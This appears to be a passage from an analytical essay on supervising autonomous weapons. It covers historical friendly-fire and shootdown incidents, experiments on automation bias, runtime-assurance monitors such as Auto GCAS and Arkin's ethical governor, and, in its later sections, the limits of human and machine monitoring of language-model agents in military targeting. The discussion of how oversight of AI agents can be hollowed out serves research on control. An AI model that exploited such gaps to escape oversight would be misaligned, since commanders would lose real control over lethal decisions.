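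Machines caused or contributed to the initial mistake in every case. Patriot's software and the Soviet satellites produced false results. Crowe noted that the Aegis combat system on Vincennes had recorded the airliner's flight correctly, but that its displays made it hard to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. He recommended showing this on the large screen. On Gettysburg the equipment failed without the crew realising it, which is worse than an obvious failure because people go on trusting the equipment.

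More time helps only if someone in the chain uses it to look for new evidence. It would certainly have helped the Tornado crew. It would have made less difference on Vincennes, where the correct altitude was available throughout and would have taken a few seconds to read. Gettysburg's crew had several hours to learn the plan for the fighters' return.

Wrong information shared by several layers of supervision did more of the harm. Less, Rogers and the adviser all relied on the operator's report or on one like it, so they were not three independent checks. Suppose each of three supervisors would catch 70 per cent of wrongly labelled tracks. If they check independently, only 0.3³, or about 3 per cent, get past all three. If they all depend on the same operator, they are right or wrong together, and 30 per cent get past. Petrov, by contrast, had the satellite images as well as the computers,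 and could expect radar data soon to show whether the attack was real.

Deference let the shared error persist, and it worked in both directions. Junior people on Gettysburg did not challenge their captain, while more senior officers on Vincennes accepted what junior operators told them. Crowe defended this acceptance as unavoidable because nobody in a battle can check every report. But he sensibly suggested that air-defence officers should confirm important reports, such as a descent, especially when they arrive just before the captain fires. On Vincennes, that would have required one glance at a console in the last 20 or 30 seconds.

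A supervisor further away could help in the same way. If Less had asked for the aircraft's altitude before agreeing, somebody would have had to read it out. Such a question adds new information to the chain, which is more useful than having another officer agree to the same report.

### Shots that nobody investigated

Investigators already know that the aircraft was an airliner or a friendly fighter, so clues pointing that way look clearer to them than they did to the crew. Their judgements about what was reasonable are also less consistent than their timelines. Crowe wrote that Rogers had no other "prudent or responsible course", while the Navy reached almost the opposite verdict on Hodges, whose mistake killed nobody. The evidence explains part of the difference, since Rogers was in a gunfight and Hodges had more signs that the aircraft were friendly. But in 1988 the United States was also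 defending its conduct to the world, and Crowe's review placed the main responsibility on Iran.

Successful interventions are recorded in much less detail. The day before Vincennes fired, the cruiser Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that its crew thought might be a threat. The Vincennes investigation mentions this in a sentence or two, without explaining who on Halsey considered firing or why they did not. Gettysburg's crew tracked a third F/A-18 as a target but did not fire, which may be the decision from that night most useful to understand. Even Rogers's decision to wait at 20 miles would have gone unnoticed if he had then let the airliner pass.

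An intervention can also cause harm. In June 1988 the frigate Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another airliner. The incident is on record because air traffic controllers complained.

These gaps make it impossible to work out from accidents how often supervisors succeed. Five wrongful shots could come from a chain that stopped 95 of 100 wrongful shots, or from one that stopped only five of ten. To know which, navies and armies would have to record the tracks they nearly fired on and later identify them.

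## How well do people supervise under time pressure?

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer to every trial and can count successes as well as mistakes. Experiments so far have mostly tested how well people keep track of several machines at once and how well they notice when a machine's advice is wrong.

### How many machines can one person watch?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied teams of ground robots, proposed a limit called fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to correct it.

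fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each machine can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the supervisor can attend to six others before the first needs attention again, which gives a fan-out of 7.

With seven machines, this supervisor is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped sharply once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each machine takes a seventh of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor can handle at most four and stay under 70 per cent.

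Cummings and Mitchell also added the time that machines spend waiting. A machine may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the machines in the example wait 5 seconds in the queue and 15 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out falls from 7 to 60/30 + 1, or 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays by asking 12 people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the software's four versions. The most automated version used a veto rule, arming and firing the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

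Putting the measured delays into the formula cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 per cent for the veto version and by up to 67 per cent for the others. Most of the delay came from problems that operators had not noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queuing, and their share of the total grew from 63 per cent in the easier session to 72 per cent in the harder one. A 30-second veto is therefore of little use to an operator who is looking at another drone.

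One version of the software recommended ways to spread out the busiest periods. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Three users are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason not to assume that more advice always frees a supervisor's attention.

A larger simulation put 42 US Navy personnel in charge of 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators had to redirect them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was happening. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

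Fan-out counts a late response as a loss of efficiency, but a veto on a weapon has no effect if it arrives after the point of no return. The number of shots that need review at the same time therefore matters more than the average workload. In the loitering munition example, the operator needed 15 seconds to stop a dive that lasted 22. If three munitions start their dives at the same moment, the operator can stop only one of them, even after a quiet hour.

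### A hundred vehicles and one commander

One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to the whole group. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, with field exercises about every six months, mostly at urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker used the exercises to find out whether a mixed swarm would overload its commander (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

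According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments to it, as a quarterback does. Every ten minutes the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also used physiological sensors. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's system, which aimed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

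These trials are good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that the same person could check its shots. If 100 vehicles each proposed one target during a ten-minute play, the commander would have six seconds for each target and no time left to run the swarm. A mission can also survive a few minutes of overload, but the only chance to stop several shots could fall within those minutes.

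The number of machines or targets may also change abruptly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips barely affected accuracy, but after a jump of eight, viewers were less accurate than when the previous clip had shown the same number of drones. After small reductions, they kept reporting a higher workload, as if they had not recovered from the larger group.

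Spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target, and the two groups had only 16 and 18 people. But the result fits what one would expect on the frigate. An operator who has been watching two tracks and suddenly has ten may need a moment to adjust, and that moment may be most of the time available against a fast missile.

### Following a machine that is wrong

A supervisor who looks in time may still accept a wrong answer. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions, Cummings warned that people tend not to search for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. This automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which the person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which the person misses something because the machine gave no alert.

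*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow worthless advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

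When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in a university sample of 135 people and 67 per cent of the time in an online sample of 423. Its disagreement reduced accuracy from 72 to 54 per cent in the university sample and from 65 to 41 per cent, worse than chance, in the online sample. A machine that only displayed its answer in a text box had nearly as much influence as a talking humanoid. Participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so time pressure on the decision does not explain these results.

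The participants were less foolish than these figures suggest. The symbol had gone, so they could not check it, and nobody had told them that the advice was random. Suppose a person who is right 72 per cent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is the one in the right is:

(0.8 × 0.28) / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72) = 61 per cent

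Switching is then the sensible choice. The mistake was to think so highly of the robot without having seen any record of its accuracy. The online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. A supervisor who can look at the radar again has a better option than trusting either the machine or memory.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features they could check themselves, such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it as either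 extensively tested and trained or still in training.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people readier to follow the AI, though some of these changes were corrections. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3 percentage points. Difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this figure does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

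Most of the participants were also poor at the task. In the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the results are better evidence about novices than about people who can recognise an aircraft.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, a later experiment gave the same test to people closer to a real crew, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. On the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent.

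Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, which makes both groups look better than they were. When the AI was wrong, cadets accepted its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, according to estimates adjusted for other differences.

Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also scored much higher in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the civilians, who had taken the test three years earlier. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the comparison cannot show which part of a cadet's education or selection made the difference.

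The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The advice was equally unreliable in both conditions. Heeding such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but a misleading test report could do more harm to a crew that takes testing seriously than to one that ignores it.

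Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found that cadets' judgements were not very stable even after three months of working with an adviser. The 62 US military cadets did command exercises with a robot or a human adviser, then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians in a war to saving all the soldiers. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 moved towards that option. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

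The dilemma had no right answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily an error. The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, a supervisor whose view of civilian deaths depends on the last recommendation is a weak check on the person or machine that makes it.

In both cadet experiments, participants changed their answers about as often after advice from a machine as after advice from a human. In Tossell and colleagues' experiment, 49 per cent changed their answer after the robot's first recommendation and 48 per cent after the human's. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of cases with an AI and 6.1 per cent with a human analyst. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. If so, putting a staff officer between the software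 and the supervisor would not remove that deference, especially if the officer's opinion came from the same software.

### When the machine is usually right

People also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues measured it in about 45 per cent of trials for both cadets and civilians, but their measure includes people who were confident in their first answer. They cite the Vincennes as a real example, because its combat system had correct data on the airliner when the crew did not.

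When a machine is very reliable, supervisors reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Suppose a gun's software selects 1,000 targets and 990 are correct. Its supervisor stops nine of the ten wrong shots but also vetoes 5 per cent of the right ones, so about 50 of roughly 59 vetoes are mistaken. A commander who reads the log could easily conclude that the supervisor should intervene less.

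That conclusion may be wrong. The supervisor has prevented nine wrongful shots but caused about 50 missed threats, which is worthwhile if a wrongful shot is more than about five and a half times as bad as a missed threat. That is probably not true for a gun facing missiles, but it could easily be true for a munition over a market. An order to trust the machine would suit the gun but could remove most of the value of supervising the munition.

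Bad advice was probably easier to resist in the experiments than it would be in service, because the advisers were wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew whose software has been right for six months has little reason to expect an error on the next track.

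### Does a second supervisor help?

On Vincennes, supervisors who relied on the same report were wrong together. Most pairs of supervisors probably fall somewhere between that and full independence. If *p* is each supervisor's chance of missing an error and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, the chance that both supervisors miss an error is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. So the second supervisor catches less than half of the errors that the first one misses.

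| Correlation | Both miss the error | Second misses it, if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Besides sharing a radar picture, two supervisors who trained with the same software may both have learned its mistakes, even if one of them later works without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments on people who classified images with help from a biased AI. In the third, they kept making the AI's kind of error after the help ended.

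Around 2000, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in simulated flights to see whether a second person helped. The crews were about as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and about as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. The results were broadly similar for students and professional pilots. Training students about automation bias made them less likely to follow contradicted instructions but no less likely to miss unflagged problems, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

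The correlation would be lower if the second supervisor had a camera instead of the radar, or if each supervisor had to reach a view before hearing the other's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a similar rule for one person working alone, who could be required to think for a set period before seeing the machine's advice.

A second opinion takes time that the supervisor may not have. On the frigate, the tactical action officer had only five seconds to spare against a Mach 2.5 missile, so a second opinion that took five seconds would use all of it. Two supervisors could instead check the track at the same time, with either able to stop the shot. But if each wrongly vetoes 5 per cent of correct shots and their mistakes are independent, together they would veto nearly 10 per cent.

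Armies also have strong reasons to use fewer people, because software lets a small staff process many more targets. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to match the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff probably lacks some people who would have noticed that a target looked wrong, but the reduction did not remove 2,000 independent checks, because many of the support staff did work that the software now does.

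### Short tests and long watches

In *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) screened 642 publications for research on what influences operators' decisions to use these weapons. They found none that directly examined how operators in the field make those decisions. Most of the publications dealt with governance, design and development. The experiments with cadets have brought the research closer to military users, but the cadets were identifying aircraft in a survey, not supervising live weapons.

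The finding that queues form should carry over from students to trained crews, because nobody can examine two complex targets in the time needed for one. Training may shorten each check and so let a crew supervise more machines. The exact rates at which people accept bad advice are much less likely to carry over, since they depend on how well the person knows the task, how reliable the machine has been and whether any other evidence is available.

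Real crews may supervise better or worse than volunteers. An experienced operator may recognise at once that a supposed missile is flying like an aircraft, which a student probably would not. But a student in an experiment is in no danger, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful. A person who expects to die in 30 seconds may search less carefully for evidence that the threat is false.

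The length of a shift also matters. The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, while a real watch lasts hours and may pass without a target. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. After approving many harmless requests, these supervisors stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervisors gradually lose the skills they would need to take over, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

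Their paper is an argument from earlier research and does not concern weapons. Training and discipline may slow the decline in weapons operators, but Patriot crews had the same combination of long inactivity, routine drills and little practice at judging ambiguous tracks. A 12-minute experiment would not show how such a crew performs after six months.

Navies and armies could learn more by planting false tracks and wrong classifications in long exercises, with live weapons disconnected and the crew unaware of when the errors will come. They would need many trials, because a crew that misses one error in twenty still has nearly a 5 per cent chance of catching 60 in a row, and a crew that misses one in a hundred has the same chance of catching about 300.

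## Can a faster machine supervise the weapon?

When a fast missile first appears close to the frigate, nobody aboard has time to stop a mistaken shot, but a program can check a track against a stored rule in a few milliseconds. This is the argument for a machine supervisor, a program separate from the weapon's targeting software that can block or stop the weapon's actions. Some of the best evidence that such a supervisor can work comes from fighter aircraft, where similar programs keep pilots from flying into the ground.

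### The pilot who could not respond

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the pilot to recover three times, as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, shouting the last time. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

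The instructor noticed the dive, judged it correctly and gave the right order in time. The order had no effect because the instructor, unlike Auto GCAS, could not move the controls and had to rely on the student to carry it out.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16, it always rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft is clear.

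The designers of the automatic system for preventing crashes into the ground ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. To find out how long the system could wait before acting, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers then set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, it has not interfered, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

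The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in flight tests without a failure. That is a strong record, but a system that failed on average once in 560 attempts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many without a failure.

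Inaction is also a more reliable sign of trouble for Auto GCAS than for a weapon's supervisor. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so a pilot who has done nothing with 1.5 seconds left has almost certainly lost consciousness or lost track of the danger. But an operator who has not stopped a gun may have checked the target and approved of the shot.

### A simple program over a complicated one

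Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple program watches a more complicated controller and overrules it at a boundary. The arrangement has four parts:

- The primary controller does the job. It can be a person, a neural network or any other software.
- The monitor checks whether the primary controller's next command would cross the boundary.
- The backup controller has a safe action ready.
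- The switch passes the primary controller's command through, or replaces it with the backup.

This design is attractive mainly because engineers can prove things about the simple parts without understanding the complicated one. Civil aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a rate of one in a billion flight hours, which nobody can demonstrate by test flights alone. A mathematical proof can cover a short rule and a standard manoeuvre, but rarely a large neural network. The proof also remains valid when the primary controller changes, so an army that updated its targeting software every month would not have to verify the monitor again each time, as long as the weapon still flew in the same way.

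The monitor has to act before the forbidden state, at the last point from which the backup can still avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. If a car can slow down at a rate *a*, then its speed *v* is safe at a distance *d* from the wall only if:

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A similar calculation applies to a loitering munition that must not cross a line on the map. If it flies at speed *v* and turns with a sideways acceleration *a*, its turning radius is *v*²/*a*. If it is flying straight at the line, it has to start turning at least one radius away, and it also covers some ground while the supervisor reacts. The table uses the Switchblade's cruising and sprint speeds, an assumed turn of one *g*, and reaction times of half a second for a program and five seconds for an operator.

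| Speed | Program must act at | Operator must act at |
|---|---|---|
| 101 km/h | About 90 m from the line | About 220 m from the line |
| 161 km/h | About 230 m from the line | About 430 m from the line |

The program can let the munition search closer to the line without losing the ability to turn it back. Speed still matters a great deal, because the munition's turning radius grows with the square of its speed.

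All this depends on having a safe action to fall back on. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft that cannot simply stop can fly a safe circle instead. A munition can do the same until its battery runs low, so it also needs somewhere harmless to come down. The frigate's gun has no equivalent, because holding fire could lose the ship and a shell cannot turn back. A monitor should therefore block the gun only for a very good reason, such as a friendly ship in the line of fire. It could at least do so quickly: a program that cut a burst short after a tenth of a second would let the gun fire seven or eight rounds, compared with 150 under the operator in the earlier example.

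A weapon with several monitors would also need a rule for conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the US Air Force's combined system, which covers collisions with the ground and with other aircraft.

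### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, applied a related idea to the decision to attack. With his students he designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's main software proposes a lethal action.
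2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with stored prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks any of them, the governor suppresses it.
4. It looks for a stored rule that requires the attack. If there is none, it suppresses the attack.
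5. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings. If it can find no way of attacking that keeps the harm below a set limit, it suppresses the attack.
6. If the attack passes every check, the governor permits it. Otherwise it reports the rule that blocked the attack, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

The weapon holds fire by default, as under a consent rule, but a program called the governor gives the consent. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The main software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another simulation, the target was a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted an attack that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi.

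These simulations show that the logic runs, but they provide very little evidence of how it would perform in a war. Arkin's team invented the weapon statistics and the limits on acceptable harm, and assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Department of Defense would use the system.

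### A separate source of facts

The governor's main weakness as a supervisor is the assumption about identification. It checks the proposed attack against the rules but relies largely on the robot's own sensors for the facts. In 2003, a governor above the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have received the classification "anti-radiation missile" from the same computer that had made the mistake, and would probably have found no rule against firing. A second check catches few errors if it depends on the same information as the first, as when two human supervisors share a radar picture.

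A better monitor would use its own source of data. A program that blocked any shot at a track carrying a friendly symbol, like those the lawyer noticed on the night of the Gettysburg shooting, might have prevented the loss without relying on the ship's faulty identification equipment. Such a program would sometimes delay firing at a real missile close to a friendly aircraft. It would have been useless earlier that evening, when the network that shares positions was down.

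The monitor therefore has to detect its own failures. Auto GCAS checks that its components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If a part it depends on has failed, it does not activate, and the pilot flies without it. That is a sensible default for a fighter, but if a weapon's monitor switched off in the same way, the weapon would fire unchecked. If a failed monitor blocked every shot instead, the frigate would lose its last defence. People have to choose between these responses beforehand, write the monitor's rules and test it, so a machine supervisor adds a layer to the chain of supervision without ending it.

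### Which limits can a program check?

A program can check a limit reliably if the limit depends on a few quantities that sensors can measure.

| Limit | What the program has to compare | Can a simple rule check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Positions with a map | Yes, with a margin for error |
| Time | The clock with the authorised period | Yes |
| No-strike list | The target's position with the listed sites | Yes, but only for sites on the list |
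| Number of attacks | A running count with a maximum | Yes |
| Surrender | A person's behaviour with signs of giving up | Only as well as software can recognise it |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm with expected military advantage | Only after people have put both on a scale |

Even the easy checks depend on information that someone has already recorded. A program that blocks every attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital will not protect a clinic that opened in a school last week and has not yet been listed. Within that limit, the checks can cover more than single movements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a high-level command would leave a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

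Surrender is much harder to recognise. Soldiers may raise their hands, drop their weapons, wave a cloth or lie too badly wounded to do any of these. Arkin's design includes a step that reclassifies a surrendered or wounded person as a non-combatant, but something first has to recognise the surrender, probably image-recognition software, which is as hard to verify as the targeting software it would supervise.

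Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Arkin's prototype applies this rule using a table of five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At the lowest level of necessity, the table permits no collateral damage, and at the highest it permits even the most severe. The prototype can look up the answer instantly, but people have to fill in the table and assign a level of necessity to each target, and the right level can change. A bridge may be vital an hour before an enemy column crosses it and almost worthless an hour afterwards. If nobody updates the level, the program will assess the attack using a judgement made for earlier circumstances.

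### Agents that interpret their orders

These checks are hardest to apply to AI agents that run on language models, like those behind chatbots. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. A person may still choose whether to attack, but the agents influence which targets that person sees.

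Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that such agents leave human judgement with no real effect in the parts of the kill chain where they work. She is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and other sources into one picture. A commander might tell an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent's usefulness comes from four features, and Davidovic thinks each of them takes a decision away from people:

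- Initiative: the agent chooses when to direct another sensor at the trucks and when to consult a person.
- Interpretation: it makes sense of unstructured material such as patrol reports, and of its own instructions, including those about when to consult a person.
- Goal-directedness: it breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.
- Dynamic memory: its past observations affect how it treats new ones, so it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer.

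Her fairly modest test is that human judgement should form part of an ordinary explanation of why a particular target was struck. A person's approval at the end fails this test if the agent's selection and reading of the evidence explain most of the outcome.

One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She agrees that a person need not make every decision, but replies that the agent's changing goals and memory put the designers too far from the outcome for their intentions to explain it.

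Another objection is that people could monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously but argues that an agent processes too much, too unpredictably, for anyone to follow in real time. Another AI would have to monitor the agent, interpret what it was doing, and report to the human. The human would then be judging whether the agent seemed to be working properly rather than whether the target was the right one. She leaves open whether this arrangement could be good enough.

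The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor who receives evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but does so because the officer left out the video.

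The comparison is persuasive, though human staff can also mislead a commander, as the adviser on the Vincennes did. Supervision depends on whether the commander can check the evidence behind the summary. That may be possible for one target, but not for hundreds a day.

Davidovic's claim that any oversight would need another agent is too broad. A monitor that blocks attacks outside a boundary doesn't need to follow the agent's reasoning, because it only checks where the attack would land. She herself recommends that parts of the system controlling an agent should not depend on a language model's interpretation. But a boundary check would not detect that the agent had overlooked a report of children on the truck. She is probably right that a human would need either much more time or another AI to catch errors of that kind.

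### Can an AI intermediary do the job?

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a machine layer that would measure how much control people still have over a military agent. It takes six measurements, such as how closely the agent's understanding of an order matches the operator's and how recently the two were last synchronised. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest becomes the overall score. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it must enter a predefined safe state. As with Oktenli's authority check, something outside the agent enforces the restrictions.

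Another of the six measurements adds up scores for how hard each of the agent's actions is to undo. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop for fresh authorisation. A simple program could enforce that limit, but measuring whether an agent has understood an order requires the sort of interpretation that worries Davidovic. Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an imaginary mission of eight surveillance drones, in which the control score falls from 0.92 to 0.58 and then recovers. Because the numbers are made up, the example shows how the rules fit together but not whether the score would track real control.

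Language models can already grade the work of other agents, but not yet very dependably. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cite a benchmark on which no model judge did well across all types of task. The judges' verdicts can also change when the grading instructions are reworded but mean the same thing. Richard and colleagues therefore consider model judges better suited to sorting cases for review than to certifying a system. One of their interviewees added that faster monitoring trades off against accuracy and cost, which matters if the monitor is there because people are too slow.

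### The assumption that nobody tested

Richard and colleagues also asked whether existing tests can justify confidence in military agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. These fall into four groups:

- Specifiability: testers can describe in advance what the system might do.
- Stability: the system will behave tomorrow as it did in the test.
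- Composability: parts that work separately will work together.
- Supervisability: an operator understands the system well enough, and has the awareness, authority and time, to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

They conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. For the first three groups, they look for narrower claims that tests could support, such as trusting an agent only in a defined role, or checking its most serious actions against fixed rules before it takes them. They identify supervisability as the largest gap but do not assess it.

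They give two reasons. Supervisability is a property of the operator and the system together, so measuring it requires experiments on people, which their collection of testing practices does not include. It also depends on stability. Nobody can judge whether operators trust an agent the right amount without knowing how reliable the agent is, and an agent that keeps memories can change from week to week even if nobody updates its software. If operators caught 90 per cent of its errors in March, that figure might be different in June.

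The review covers only public documents, so secret programmes or informal practice may already fill part of the gap. It also infers the problems from how agents and tests work, without testing any agents. Still, the US Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, and Richard and colleagues warn that, until criteria for supervisability exist, promises of human oversight rest on an operator being present rather than on evidence that the operator can do the job.

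One proposal is to record how often operators reject an agent's recommendations, and why. The count alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose an operator approves 995 of 1,000 recommendations. If the agent made five mistakes and the operator rejected exactly those, the supervision was perfect. If it made 50, the operator missed at least 45, but the approval rate would be the same. Testers could distinguish these cases by planting errors, as they could with a gun crew, but they would have to repeat the exercise as the agent's memory changed.

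## Does control pass to the people who decide earlier?

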